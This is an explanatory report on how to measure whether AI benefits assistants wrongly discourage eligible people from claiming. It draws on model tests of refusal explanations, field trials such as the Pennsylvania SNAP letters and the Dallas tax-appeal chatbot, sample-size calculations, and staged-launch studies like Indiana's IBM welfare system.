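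An explanation can have recourse validity without leading the person to a change that works. For example, a benefit might exclude both students who work less than 20 hours a week and students who live with their parents. A student who works 10 hours and lives at home fails both rules. An explanation that cites only the first rule still has recourse validity, because leaving college would solve both problems. But a student who reads it will probably try to work more hours, and the agency will refuse them again.

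### The test of 20 models

Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into code. Three covered SNAP, public housing and federal student aid, and the other four covered access to computer systems. The study used 420 invented refusals, half of them with several reasons, and scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models. A separate model picked out the facts each explanation cited, and the code calculated whether changing those facts could reverse the refusal.

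| Models | Refusals with several reasons that got a recourse-valid explanation |
|---|---|
| 11 small open models | 23% to 70% |
| 4 larger open models | 44% to 97% |
| 5 frontier models | 92% to 99% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, two of the frontier (leading commercial) models, both scored 99%. The frontier models did worse on refusals with more reasons, averaging 84% on those with four or more.

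When a refusal had several reasons, checking whether explanations were correct hardly helped to find the useless ones. The study measured whether each explanation cited a reason that really applied. If an evaluator used that measure to tell a useful explanation from a useless one, the guess would be right 49% of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance. For small open models explaining refusals with only one reason, the same measure was right 93% of the time, because the person needed to know only the true reason.

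Judge models had the same problem when they rated explanations for correctness. In the study, three of them gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, but their ratings identified the useful explanation only 56% to 62% of the time. When asked whether the application would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts cited, GPT-6 Luna was right 97% of the time, Gemma-4-31B 92% and Qwen3.8-27B only 67%. An evaluator should ask the judge about the outcome, and should check its answers against exact calculations before relying on it.

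### From possible changes to working advice

The 92% to 99% figure is an upper limit on how often people could succeed by following these explanations, because it counts any change to the cited facts that would reverse the refusal. Arunkumar V also tested the advice as written. When 13 models, including two of the frontier ones, wrote to the applicant, 37% to 95% of their explanations had recourse validity, but making exactly the changes the models proposed reversed the refusal in only 8% to 56% of cases. Arunkumar V asked the models to explain the refusal, not to say what to change, so some may have proposed nothing specific.

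Evaluators of benefits assistants can run the same test. They ask the assistant why the agency refused an invented client and what the client should do, change the case exactly as the assistant advised, and run the coded rules again. If the rules still refuse the client, the advice has failed, even if the explanation was accurate.

Asking for every rule behind the refusal raised recourse validity by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models that had started below 90%. The explanations also got longer, with the small models citing 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3. Arunkumar V notes that official guidance on Regulation B, the US lending rule, advises lenders that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. A letter that follows this guidance could still leave out a reason that would cause another refusal.

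Access to the rules can matter even more. Gemma-4-31B, the only larger model tested without the text of the rules, fell from 97% to 58% overall and from 100% to 15% on public housing. Someone who pastes a refusal letter into a general chatbot may face a similar problem unless the chatbot looks up the rules first.

### How far this applies to real refusals

The coded rules are much simpler than real ones. The SNAP version covers only one-person households and reduces each case to ten facts, such as whether the applicant is a student. The study also gave every possible combination of facts the same weight, so unusual combinations count as much as ordinary ones. On that basis, 2,176 of the 3,108 possible SNAP refusals (70%) have several reasons. The true share is probably lower, because people who apply usually have some grounds for thinking they qualify.

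The harm depends heavily on that share. If 20% of real refusals have several reasons, a model that gives useless explanations for 5% of those refusals gives them to 1% of all people refused. For a small model that fails on 60% of them, the figure is 12%. An agency could find the real share by recording every reason that applied in a sample of refusals, rather than only the one in the letter.

Some applicants can't reverse a refusal with any change they could reasonably make. Among the study's refusals with several reasons, facts such as age or citizenship alone ruled out approval in 45% of SNAP cases and 86% of public housing cases. An assistant should tell these people that reapplying won't help unless the rules change. The study doesn't measure whether models do this.

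It also assumes that the agency applied its rules correctly, but the federal reviews of SNAP refusals show that agencies sometimes don't. Someone wrongly refused may need to appeal rather than change their savings or hours. If the assistant only explains why the refusal was right, it makes a discouragement error, and the person may miss the 90-day limit for requesting a hearing. A test of advice after refusals should therefore include cases in which the agency made a mistake and the reference answer is to appeal.

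## Running field experiments on advice and claims

The estimate that people follow roughly half of the false "no" answers they get comes from quizzes and staged conversations, where nobody had a benefit at stake. A field experiment measures real claims. Researchers choose at random who gets advice, wait several months and count the claims in each group. The group without the advice shows what the other group would have done without it (the counterfactual).

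### What researchers can randomize

Researchers could not ethically give half of a group of eligible people a false "no" and then count how many fail to claim, because some of those people would lose months of food money. Instead, they have to randomize something they have reason to think will help.

| What half of the people get | What the comparison measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the assistant | The net effect of all its answers | People it helps can cancel out people it puts off |
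| A correction of a common false "no" | Claims that the false belief was preventing | Researchers can't withhold it from someone they know the assistant misled |
| An added prompt about another benefit | Claims lost when an assistant doesn't mention it | People may apply and never get paid |

Experiments that correct wrong advice need the most care. If researchers see in a chat log that an assistant wrongly discouraged a woman from claiming, they should tell her rather than put her in the comparison group. They can still randomize who gets a general notice, such as "most states have dropped the savings limit", before anyone knows who needs it. Or they can correct everybody and randomize who also gets help with the form. If an agency can't reach everyone at once, it can randomize the order in which it contacts people.

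Official records are the best source for the outcome because they cover people who would never answer a survey. A small trial in Pennsylvania in 1993 relied on a follow-up survey and got answers from only 32 of the households that had received information about SNAP. Records also show whether a claim led to a payment. Researchers should compare everybody in the two groups, including people who never opened the letter or the chatbot. People who open letters differ from people who don't, so comparing only those who opened them with the other group would undo the randomization.

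### A letter to older people in Pennsylvania

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, report a trial with about 30,000 Pennsylvanians aged 60 or over who were on Medicaid but not SNAP, and so were probably eligible for SNAP. In early 2016, the researchers randomly divided them into three equal groups. The head of the state's human services department wrote to one group to tell them they probably qualified and give them a number to call to apply. Another group got an almost identical letter with the number of Benefits Data Trust, a nonprofit whose staff filled in the application, helped to collect documents and dealt with questions from the state. The third group got nothing.

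| | No letter | Letter | Letter and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled in SNAP within nine months | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| Gain over no letter | | 5 points | 12 points |
| Cost per extra person enrolled | | About $20 | About $60 |

*Take-up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that more than 85% of the nine-month effect had appeared after four months and about 90% of it remained after 23 months. The letters therefore led to new claims and didn't just bring forward claims that people would have made anyway. Leaving out the reminder postcard that normally followed eight weeks after the letter made the letter about 20% less effective.

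About 30% of people in each letter group called the number. The state refused around 22% of applications in all three groups, so the helpers seem to have raised enrollment mainly by getting more people to apply, not by getting weak applications approved. The helpers spent an average of 47 minutes on the phone with each caller who applied, so a chatbot that only answers questions is closer to the letter than to this service.

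The extra enrollees were not the people in most need. Nobody can pick them out individually, because the 11% who enrolled after a letter include the 6% who would have enrolled without one. But researchers can work out their average. If *T* is the average benefit of enrollees in the letter group and *C* is the average in the group without a letter, the marginal claimants (the people who enrolled only because of the letter) received on average

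(11 × *T* − 6 × *C*)/5.

With invented averages of $125 for *T* and $140 for *C*, that comes to $107 a month. This assumes that the letter discouraged nobody from claiming, which is reasonable because it opened with "Good news!"

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo found that people who claimed only because of the letter or phone help received lower benefits and had been less sick than people who enrolled without any letter. They were also more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. The 70% who didn't call looked needier on all these measures than the people who did. So the letter and the phone help both worked, but they worked best for people who had somewhat less to gain.

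These results may not carry over to everyone who is missing out. The study left out Philadelphia and included only people already on Medicaid. In a national survey, only about 20% of older people with low incomes and no SNAP were on Medicaid. SNAP take-up was also unusually low among older people, at 42% in 2012 compared with 83% overall, which left more room for a letter to increase it.

### Why some letters work and others don't

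Trials that give people information about benefits have produced very different results. Bhargava and Manoli wrote to low-income American tax filers who probably qualified for the earned income tax credit. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo report that the average letter raised claims by 22 percentage points, or about half. According to Castell and colleagues, simple wording that made the credit easy to notice mattered most, and attempts to reduce shame or to make claiming look like less work had no effect. The gains from reminders about this credit did not last into the following year, when people had to claim again.

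Linos and colleagues then tried similar messages on people who would be filing a tax return for the first time, and found no effect on take-up. They concluded that people who are hard to reach often need more hands-on help and a simpler process. Bettinger and colleagues tested information with and without such help in one trial. Telling low-income families about financial aid for college had no detectable effect, but also helping them with the form raised college enrollment by 8 percentage points, or about 25%.

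This is largely because people who already file taxes have done most of what the credit requires by the time they read the letter, while first-time filers still have to complete a whole tax return.

In the French trials, meetings with social workers raised take-up and an online eligibility calculator had no clear effect, which supports this explanation. In the larger trial, Castell and colleagues invited half of 60,000 job seekers with small or no unemployment claims to a meeting about 15 benefits. Only 21% of those invited attended. Over six months, 27% of the uninvited group started a new benefit, compared with about 29% of the invited group, a relative increase of 7%.

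That 2-point gain is an average over everyone invited, most of whom never had a meeting. If the invitation alone changed nothing, dividing 2 points by 21% gives a gain of roughly 9 points for the people who attended. Castell and colleagues estimate a 29% rise. The same calculation is useful for a chatbot trial where many people never open the chatbot.

The meetings raised take-up of family, housing and income benefits, which the social workers' agency ran, and the gain was bigger where the forms were harder. They had no effect on take-up of help with health insurance, which people had to request from a different office. People heard about both kinds of benefit in the same meeting, so a lack of information can't easily explain the difference.

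In a separate trial of 40,000 job seekers, the researchers emailed half of them a link to the online calculator. Of those who got the email, 67% clicked the link and 18% finished the calculation straight away. If finishing it had helped as much as attending a meeting, take-up in the emailed group would have risen by about 1.6 points. With 20,000 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect a change of about 1.2 points. So the calculator probably helped less than a meeting, though it could have had an effect too small for the trial to detect.

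The Pennsylvania result doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, because the letter alone nearly doubled enrollment even though people still faced a full application and an interview. Perhaps more of them didn't know that they qualified, or trusted a letter from a state official more than an email with a link. An evaluator shouldn't apply an effect from one of these trials to another benefit without checking how much work a claim involves.

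The French results also suggest that the people who stayed away from the meetings would have gained the most from them. Castell and colleagues estimate that attending a meeting raised take-up of income benefits by 7 points among people who came when invited, and would have raised it by 19 points among people who didn't. They extrapolated the 19-point figure using a model of how the effect changes as attending gets harder, based partly on how far people lived from the office. Still, it suggests that testing an assistant only on volunteers could miss the people it would affect most.

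### Testing an omission with an added prompt

An omission error is easier to study than a false "no", because researchers can ethically compare people who get an extra piece of information with people who get the usual service. Weixler, Valant and colleagues made this kind of comparison in Louisiana in 2024, using a trial version of the state's online SNAP application (*An Assist in Getting Public Assistance*). Families probably also qualified for WIC if the applicant was pregnant or had a child under five, but the ordinary form didn't mention it.

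The researchers randomly chose some applicants to see a notice about WIC with a link to apply. Others saw the notice and a button that sent their details to the health department. The researchers matched names and dates of birth to WIC's records. The results cover 1,443 households that weren't already on WIC.

| | No mention of WIC | Notice and link | Notice and button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied for WIC | 29% | 38% | 37% |
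| Enrolled in WIC | 24% | About 28% (both groups combined) | |

In the groups that saw a notice, applications rose by eight or nine percentage points, but enrollment rose by only about four. The enrollment gain is uncertain, with a rough 95% confidence interval from a one-point fall to a nine-point rise. The button did no better than the link, probably because both groups still had to attend an appointment with a WIC clinic. Among families with a child over one, the notices raised applications by 88%. Many parents wrongly think WIC offers nothing beyond infant formula, which would explain the large increase.

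An AI assistant that explains SNAP to a pregnant woman and never mentions WIC makes the same omission as the ordinary form. If the Louisiana figures applied, about nine fewer in every 100 such families would apply for WIC, but only about four fewer would receive it. An evaluator who counted applications would therefore overstate the loss about twofold.

### Why a false "no" is not a true "yes" in reverse

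If a letter with a true "yes" raises enrollment by five points, a false "no" will not necessarily lower it by five, because the two kinds of advice affect different people. In Pennsylvania, 94 out of 100 people would not have enrolled without a letter, and the letter could change the outcome only for them. A false "no" could harm only the other six, so it could lower enrollment by six points at most.

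People who ask an assistant about SNAP differ from people who get an unexpected letter, because many of those who ask have just lost a job and are already thinking about applying. If 60 out of 100 of them would have claimed, wrongly telling them they don't qualify could stop up to 60 from getting the benefit. We can't estimate the size of this loss from the five-point gain in Pennsylvania.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo describe the decision to apply with a formula that shows another difference. As before, applying is worthwhile when the chance of success times the value of the benefit exceeds the cost, or *pV* > *C*. But people act on what they believe, so they apply when

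(1 + *e*)*pV* > *C*,

where *e* is their error about the chance of success. Someone with accurate beliefs has an *e* of zero. Someone who thinks the chance is only a tenth of what it really is has an *e* of −0.9.

Suppose the true chance is 75% and the benefit is worth $1,500 a year, about the average for older SNAP recipients. Applying is worth $1,125 on average, but to a person with an *e* of −0.9 it seems to be worth only $112.50. A letter that moves *e* to −0.5 raises that perceived value to $562.50. The letter changes the person's decision only if they value the time and trouble of applying at between $112.50 and $562.50. Someone who values it at $600 still won't apply, and someone who values it at $50 would have applied anyway.

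If someone is wrongly told they don't qualify and fully believes it, *e* is −1. Applying then seems worthless to them, so they give up however easy the form is. Someone correctly told they qualify still has to do the paperwork, which is one reason letters about eligibility so often have disappointing results.

Some of the harm may be temporary. A person wrongly told they don't qualify may learn the truth from a friend or try again when their savings run out. Researchers should therefore follow claims for several months, and count a late claim as harm for the months it was delayed.

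### A chatbot for property tax appeals

The trial that comes closest to testing AI advice on real claims took place in Dallas County, Texas, in May 2026. Homeowners there can appeal against the county's valuation of their home, and a lower value means a lower tax bill. For *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) recruited 645 households to a website with information about their property, filing instructions and evidence to support an appeal. For a random half, the site also had an AI chatbot that could answer questions about their case.

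Of the households with the chatbot, 78% started a conversation. The share that filed an appeal without hiring an agent was 41.4% without the chatbot and 50.5% with it, a gain of 9.1 percentage points. Holz and colleagues think the chatbot helped people use their judgment about the information on the site. For example, according to a wiki summary of *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, it helped owners decide which nearby homes were the best comparisons for their case.

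The gain was smaller among owners with less education, owners of cheaper homes, and owners from racial or ethnic minorities. These differences were large, but the trial was too small to measure them precisely, and not all were statistically significant. Holz and colleagues call them suggestive evidence that the chatbot widened existing gaps, which is a fair description.

The chatbot in this trial helped people who were already interested in appealing, and it might do much less for people who weren't. The researchers mailed 45,200 postcards about appeals to recruit the trial's 645 households, or 1.4% of the number they wrote to. Everyone in the trial had gone to the website after getting a postcard, and 41.4% of those without the chatbot went on to file.

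The comparison group wasn't free of AI either. In a survey cited in the wiki summary, 40% of Texas homeowners who appealed without an agent had already used a general tool such as ChatGPT. The trial therefore compared a specialized chatbot with whatever else people chose to use. Any trial of access to an assistant now has this problem, because researchers can't stop the comparison group from using ChatGPT.

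### Counting the appeals that agents file

The 9.1-point gain covers only appeals that households filed themselves. Owners can also hire an agent to appeal for them. If the chatbot persuaded some owners to file alone instead of hiring an agent, they may have saved a fee, but the number of appeals didn't rise. The effect that matters for take-up is

gain in all appeals = 9.1 points + change in the share filing through an agent.

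The second number could be negative. As an invented example, suppose 8% of households without the chatbot hired an agent after visiting the site, and the chatbot led all such households to file alone instead. Agent filings would fall by 8 points, and the gain in all appeals would be only 1.1 points. If only a quarter of those households switched to filing alone, the gain would be 7.1 points.

The smaller correction is more likely. In the trial's registration, *Artificial Intelligence and Tax Behavior* (Holz, 2026), the researchers planned to exclude households that had already filed or hired an agent when the postcards arrived, around the middle of the filing period. That left the remaining households fairly little time to hire one. But the main outcome was filing without an agent, so using the 9.1 points as an effect on take-up requires checking the agent filings as well. Similarly, a benefits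 chatbot that replaces a caseworker's help may raise the number of people who apply alone without raising the total number who apply.

Appealing also doesn't always lower a tax bill. The researchers planned to check whether appeals succeeded, which is a closer measure of the money people lose when an assistant puts them off claiming.

### How an average gain can hide people put off

The chatbot raised filing on average, but it could still have put some households off filing. Each household would have filed either way, only with the chatbot, only without it, or not at all. Researchers see each household in only one condition, so they can't tell which of these four types it is. The table shows three mixtures of the types that would each produce exactly the Dallas results.

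| | Nobody put off | 10% put off | Most possible put off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would file either way | 41.4% | 31.4% | 0% |
| Would file only with the chatbot | 9.1% | 19.1% | 50.5% |
| Would file only without the chatbot | 0% | 10% | 41.4% |
| Would not file either way | 49.5% | 39.5% | 8.1% |
| **Filing rate without the chatbot** | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| **Filing rate with the chatbot** | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |

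So, based on the two filing rates alone, the share put off could be anything from 0% to 41.4%. In general, if a share *r*₀ of people claim without an assistant and a share *r*₁ claim with one, the share put off is at least *r*₀ − *r*₁ (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *r*₀ and 1 − *r*₁. A larger trial would measure the two rates more precisely, but it wouldn't narrow this range.

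The last column of the table is absurd as a description of Dallas, because it would mean that nobody was determined enough to file in both cases. The middle column is harder to dismiss, because a chatbot that gives personal advice will sometimes advise against filing. The Pennsylvania letter, by contrast, gave everybody the same encouraging message, so it is reasonable to assume that it put almost nobody off.

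Some owners lose nothing when they are put off appealing. If the county had already valued a home at less than its market price, the owner may have been right not to appeal. The researchers expected the chatbot to help people decide whether an appeal was worthwhile that year. To separate good advice from discouragement, an evaluator needs a reference answer for each household on whether to appeal.

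Three other kinds of information can narrow the range:

- **People who never open the chatbot.** In Dallas, 22% of the households with access didn't use it, and a chatbot that they never opened probably didn't change their decision. If 30% of those households filed (an invented figure), they would make up 6.6% of the chatbot group and would have filed either way. The most that the chatbot could have put off would then be 34.1%, the share of households with access that used it and didn't file.
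- **Groups in which claims fall.** Suppose filing rose by 20 points among one half of the households and fell by 2 points among the other half. The average would still be a gain of 9 points, but the chatbot must have put off at least 1% of all households. A smaller gain, which is what Holz and colleagues found for less advantaged owners, doesn't prove that it put anyone off.
- **The answers themselves.** Researchers can read the conversations in the chatbot group, check which households got a false "no" and see how many of those filed anyway.

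The comparison group has no conversations to study, but researchers can ask everyone in both groups for the facts of their case at the start. After the trial, they put all the cases to the same version of the assistant several times and mark the ones in which it tends to give a false "no". If people with those cases claimed less often in the group with access than in the comparison group, the assistant probably put them off. This compares people with similar cases, so the harm isn't hidden by the assistant helping people with other kinds of cases.

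If researchers ran the check before the trial, they would know whom the assistant was likely to mislead and would be ethically obliged to warn them. If they run it afterwards, they should contact anyone who can still claim. They also need a rule for stopping the trial early if a routine review of conversations finds serious errors.

### How many people a trial needs

An evaluator who wants to detect a small fall in claims needs a large trial. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no change. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two claim rates, the number of people needed in each group is

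*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*r*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)]/(*r*₁ − *r*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If a worse version of the advice lowered enrolment from the 11% seen after the Pennsylvania letter to 9%, the top of the formula would be 7.84 × (0.0979 + 0.0819), or 1.41. Dividing by 0.02² gives about 3,500 people per group. Detecting a fall of one point, to 10%, would take about 14,700 per group. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

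The fall in claims could easily be that small for an AI assistant. Suppose 60% of eligible people who ask would otherwise claim, the assistant gives 5% of them a false "no", and half of those people follow it. Claims then fall by 60% × 5% × 50%, or 1.5 percentage points. If only 78% of the people with access use the assistant, as in Dallas, the fall shrinks to about 1.2 points.

| Change in the claim rate | People needed in each group |
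|---|---|
| 11% to 9% | 3,500 |
| 11% to 10% | 14,700 |
| 60% to 58.5% (5% get a false "no") | 16,800 |
| 60% to 58.8% (the same, but only 78% use the assistant) | 27,600 |
| 60% to 51% (30% get a false "no") | 470 |

These figures assume that the assistant doesn't help anybody. If it also prompted 1.5% of people to claim when they otherwise wouldn't have, the first group of people asking about benefits would show no overall change, and no trial of access, however large, could detect the harm.

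By the same standard, the Dallas trial was small. With about 320 households in each group, it could reliably detect an effect of 11 points or more. Its 9.1-point result had a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 17 points. Differences between subgroups are much harder to detect, so the trial's subgroup results were imprecise. If the households had divided evenly into owners with more and less education, the trial could have reliably detected only a difference of about 22 points or more between the chatbot's effects on the two.

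A trial planned in New Haven, Connecticut, has similar limits. In *Reducing Frictions in Access to Childcare*, Neilson and Zimmerman (2026) plan to offer an AI guide to half of the families who didn't get a public pre-kindergarten place. The guide explains child care subsidies in English and Spanish, and can prepare and submit applications with a parent's permission. With 500 families in each group, they calculated that they could detect a change of 7.1 percentage points in the share of families who get a subsidy, if 20% would get it without the guide. The trial could detect a benefit as large as the one in Dallas, but would miss the harm if the guide put off one family in 50.

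A more practical approach, shown in the last row of the table, is to limit the trial to people in a situation where the assistant often gives a false "no". If tests on invented clients show that this happens to 30% of Californians with savings, for example, the trial needs only about 470 of them in each group. Researchers can't knowingly send people to a faulty assistant. But if an agency's chatbot is already in use and the agency can only introduce a correction gradually, it can randomize which users get it first. The difference in claims between the groups then shows how many claims the old answer was preventing, and nobody gets worse advice than they would have had without the trial.

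## Using the launch of a new system to detect a fall in claims

Agencies rarely randomize who gets a new system, but they often launch it in stages. A state might introduce a benefits chatbot in some counties in March and in the rest in September. Until September, the waiting counties show roughly what would have happened in the first group without the chatbot. The analyst needs only counts that agencies already keep, such as applications per county per month, so the method works even if nobody saved the conversations.

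### A worked example

These monthly figures are invented.

| | Before launch | After launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications, launch counties | 10,000 | 10,300 | +3% |
| Applications, waiting counties | 8,000 | 8,800 | +10% |
| Approvals, launch counties | 7,000 | 7,350 | +5% |
| Approvals, waiting counties | 5,600 | 6,160 | +10% |

Looking only at the launch counties, the chatbot seems harmless, because applications went up. But they went up faster in the waiting counties, perhaps because unemployment was rising across the state. At the same 10% growth, the launch counties would have had 11,000 applications, so 700 are missing. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If *L* is the count in the launch counties and *W* the count in the waiting counties, the estimated effect is

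(*L* after/*L* before)/(*W* after/*W* before) − 1 = 1.03/1.10 − 1 = −6.4%.

The same calculation for approvals gives 350 missing approvals out of an expected 7,700. So about half of the missing applications would have succeeded, and the chatbot may have been right to discourage some of the others. The approval rate in the launch counties still rose, from 70% to 71.4%.

All of this assumes that applications in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the chatbot. Nobody can observe that, but the analyst can check whether they grew at the same rate before the launch. One way is to pretend the launch happened six months earlier. If applications over that period went from 9,600 to 10,000 in the launch counties and from 7,700 to 8,000 in the waiting ones, the estimated effect of the imaginary launch is 0.3%, which is reassuring. An estimate of −5% would mean the launch counties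 were already falling behind.

If the agency launches the system first where its offices are struggling most, claims there could fall because of the offices' problems rather than the system. Choosing the launch order by lot avoids this bias and makes the launch a randomized trial.

### Indiana's automated welfare offices

*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) is the most thorough study of this kind. In December 2006, Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help process claims for SNAP, Medicaid and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which pays cash to poor families with children. About 1,500 of the state agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centers. People now applied online or by phone, and spoke to a different operator on each call instead of having their own caseworker.

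The system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. It worked so badly that the state stopped the expansion in January 2009 and ended the contract that December. The other 33 counties never got it.

IBM's system made claiming harder by adding paperwork and replacing caseworkers with overwhelmed call centers. Tens of thousands of calls went unanswered, and people had to resubmit documents that the state already had on paper. One missing document could be enough for a refusal, and the notices didn't explain what was wrong. Because the system wasn't an AI adviser, the size of the losses in Indiana doesn't indicate how many people a chatbot would put off, but the study shows that a phased launch can reveal such losses.

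Wu and Meyer used records on nearly 3 million recipients. They compared the 59 counties that got the system with 31 that didn't, leaving out the two most populous because they were so unlike the rest.

| Enrollment compared with the other counties | SNAP | TANF | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year after launch | −15% | −24% | −4% |
| Average over three years | −10% | −19% | −3% |
| Six years after launch | −3% | No difference | −2% |

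A simple before-and-after comparison would have missed much of the damage, because the recession was pushing enrollment up everywhere by the time the later counties launched. Six months after launch, the share of people on SNAP had dropped by 10% in the first 12 counties but by 3% or less in the later ones.

The true percentages are probably a little smaller than those in the table, because Wu and Meyer seem to treat changes in logarithms as percentages. Their three-year coefficient for TANF is −0.1895, which corresponds to a fall of 17.3%.

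### How well does the Indiana result hold up?

SNAP enrollment in the two groups of counties had moved closely together for 18 years before the launch. Wu and Meyer also checked that unemployment followed similar paths afterwards, since a recession that hit the IBM counties differently could have distorted the result.

Wu and Meyer also checked programs that IBM didn't run. Enrollment in Social Security and Medicare hardly changed, but enrollment in SSI and in free or cheaper school meals fell by 2% to 3%, and the fall in SSI was statistically significant. Wu and Meyer suggest that people had lost the caseworkers who used to tell them about other programs. If so, this is an omission error on the scale of a whole state. Alternatively, enrollment in the IBM counties may have been diverging from the others for unrelated reasons. A divergence of 2% or 3% would matter little for the TANF result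 but could account for most of the Medicaid result.

The Medicaid estimate is the weakest for another reason. IBM's system reached whole regions at once, so neighboring counties don't provide fully independent evidence. When Wu and Meyer allowed for this, the three-year falls in SNAP and TANF remained significant at the 10% level, but the fall in Medicaid did not.

They also compared Indiana with a "synthetic" Indiana, a weighted mix of other states (mostly Ohio, Utah, Wisconsin and Kentucky) whose SNAP enrollment had previously tracked Indiana's. At the widest gap, Indiana's enrollment was about 10% below the synthetic state's. The IBM counties had 48% of the state's caseload, so a 15% fall there should have produced a statewide gap of only about 7%. The comparison is therefore better evidence that enrollment fell than that it fell by exactly 15%.

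### Who left and who never joined

The drop in new enrollments was similar in all three programs, at 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points a month. Among people already enrolled, the share leaving each month rose by 1.05 points for TANF and 0.74 for SNAP, but by only 0.04 for Medicaid, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Families on TANF had to renew every six months, and people on Medicaid usually every twelve. To test whether the renewal rules or the type of family explained the gap, Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been on all three programs just before the launch. Over three years, their enrollment fell by 11.5% in TANF and 4.2% in SNAP, and hardly at all in Medicaid. Because these were the same people, the difference must lie mainly in the programs.

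The people lost at renewal were needier than those lost at entry. People who left SNAP in the IBM counties had 7.9% lower past incomes than the comparison predicted, and were more likely to be disabled. But people who joined SNAP there also had lower incomes, by 8.9%, so the people missing from the new enrollments were the better-off ones. This matches the Pennsylvania trial, where people who enrolled only because of a letter or phone help were less needy than other enrollees.

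An analyst who looked only at the average income of people still on SNAP would have seen it fall by 2.8% and might have concluded that the system was good at removing the people who needed help least. A test of an AI assistant should therefore separate questions about renewing benefits from questions about applying for them.

Some of the people who dropped off the rolls were probably ineligible. The share of Indiana's SNAP cases with an overpayment fell sharply after 2008 relative to the national figure. So the 15% fall in SNAP doesn't measure how many eligible people were turned away.

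Four years after the state scrapped the system, Medicaid enrollment in the IBM counties was still 2% lower. SNAP enrollment was 3% lower, though that difference could be due to chance. TANF enrollment recovered fully, probably because the program's time limits mean most recipients are new after a few years. The study doesn't show why people stayed away from Medicaid, but families who leave WIC tend to stop thinking about it, and something similar may have happened with Medicaid.

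### The Social Security telephone assistant

The Social Security Administration (SSA) added an AI assistant to its national 800 number in April 2025. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), the assistant answers 74 common questions. AARP, which represents older Americans, made about 25 test calls and described them in *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*. On some calls the assistant couldn't answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors, and on others it confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income. The calls were informal, but they show which claims to check for a fall after the launch.

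The phone service has improved a lot by the agency's own measures. *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives an average wait of 5.6 minutes, down from 28 two years earlier, with automation handling 40% of calls. These figures don't show whether people went on to claim. If the automated system wrongly told a widow that she couldn't get a survivor's benefit and she hung up, she would apparently count as a caller served. She also wouldn't be offered the agency's after-call survey, which leaves out people who speak only to the automated system.

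Everyone who called the 800 number got the assistant at the same time, so there is no group of callers who got it later to compare them with. The local field offices are more promising because they got the new phone system in stages. More than 350 offices in the Southeast and Northeast had moved to it by late April (Social Security Administration, 2025). *SSA Accomplishments* (Social Security Administration, 2025) puts the number at 841 in July, and all 1,231 had moved by the end of September. An analyst could compare survivor and SSI claims from people living near the first 350 offices with those from people living near the others.

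Unfortunately, several other things happened at once:

- The agency changed its rules and fraud checks for phone claims on April 14, according to a Social Security Administration (2025) bulletin.
- Offices lost staff through resignations and early retirement.
- A new law raised benefits for many retired public workers and their families, and probably prompted claims for exactly the spouse and survivor benefits that the assistant handled badly.
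- From July, the agency moved about 1,000 field office employees a day onto the 800 number.

The last of these weakens the comparison most, because the agency took those employees from offices that already had the new phones. Any fall in claims near those offices after July could be due to the missing staff. That leaves only a few months of usable data, and during those months people near the offices still waiting for the new phones could reach the assistant through the 800 number. Gizmodo (2025) also reported that the new system was sending some calls to other offices, so the analyst would need to group claims by home address instead of by the office that answered the call.

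Even the call counts are hard to compare across years, because the counting method changed. The inspector general reports that automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in fiscal 2025, compared with about 300,000 the year before. But until April 2025 the agency counted each automated response as a call, so a caller who asked two questions was counted twice. AARP's figure for September, after the correction, is 1.6 million, so much of the apparent rise may have come from the counting method.

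In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025), four senators asked what measures the agency had used to evaluate the assistant before extending it to field offices. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* quotes the agency's former chief information officer, Marcela Escobar-Alava, as saying her team had held back a similar assistant to make its answers consistent and accurate first.

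The agency's new appointment system offers a cleaner comparison, although it isn't an AI adviser either. Nextgov's *Social Security delays launch of new nationwide caseload system* (2026) reports that the agency postponed a national launch. Instead, according to the Social Security Administration's *Appointment Scheduling Calendar* (2026), staff began using the system for people in Nevada and Tennessee on April 27, 2026, and for 11 more states and territories on August 31. Researchers can use the four months between those dates to compare Nevada and Tennessee with places that didn't yet have the system.

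### What to record before launch

Before someone applies, the appointment system also creates a "protective filing", a dated record that they intend to claim. Most agencies have no similar record and need to start collecting some of these figures well before an assistant goes live.

| What to count | Worrying change after launch |
|---|---|
| Enquiries, by phone, website and chatbot | Enquiries rise but applications don't |
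| Applications started | Fewer than the waiting places would predict |
| Applications finished | More people give up partway |
| Approvals, and refusals by reason | Fewer approvals, even if the approval rate rises |
| Renewals due and completed | More people drop out at renewal |
| Later claims by the same people | More successful claimants who first asked months earlier |

Later claims are the most direct sign of harm in the table. If someone asks about SNAP in March, doesn't apply, and is approved in September with the same income and household, they were probably eligible all along. At $214 a month, the delay cost them $1,284. The agency can find such people only if it can match enquiries to claims, for example by phone number.

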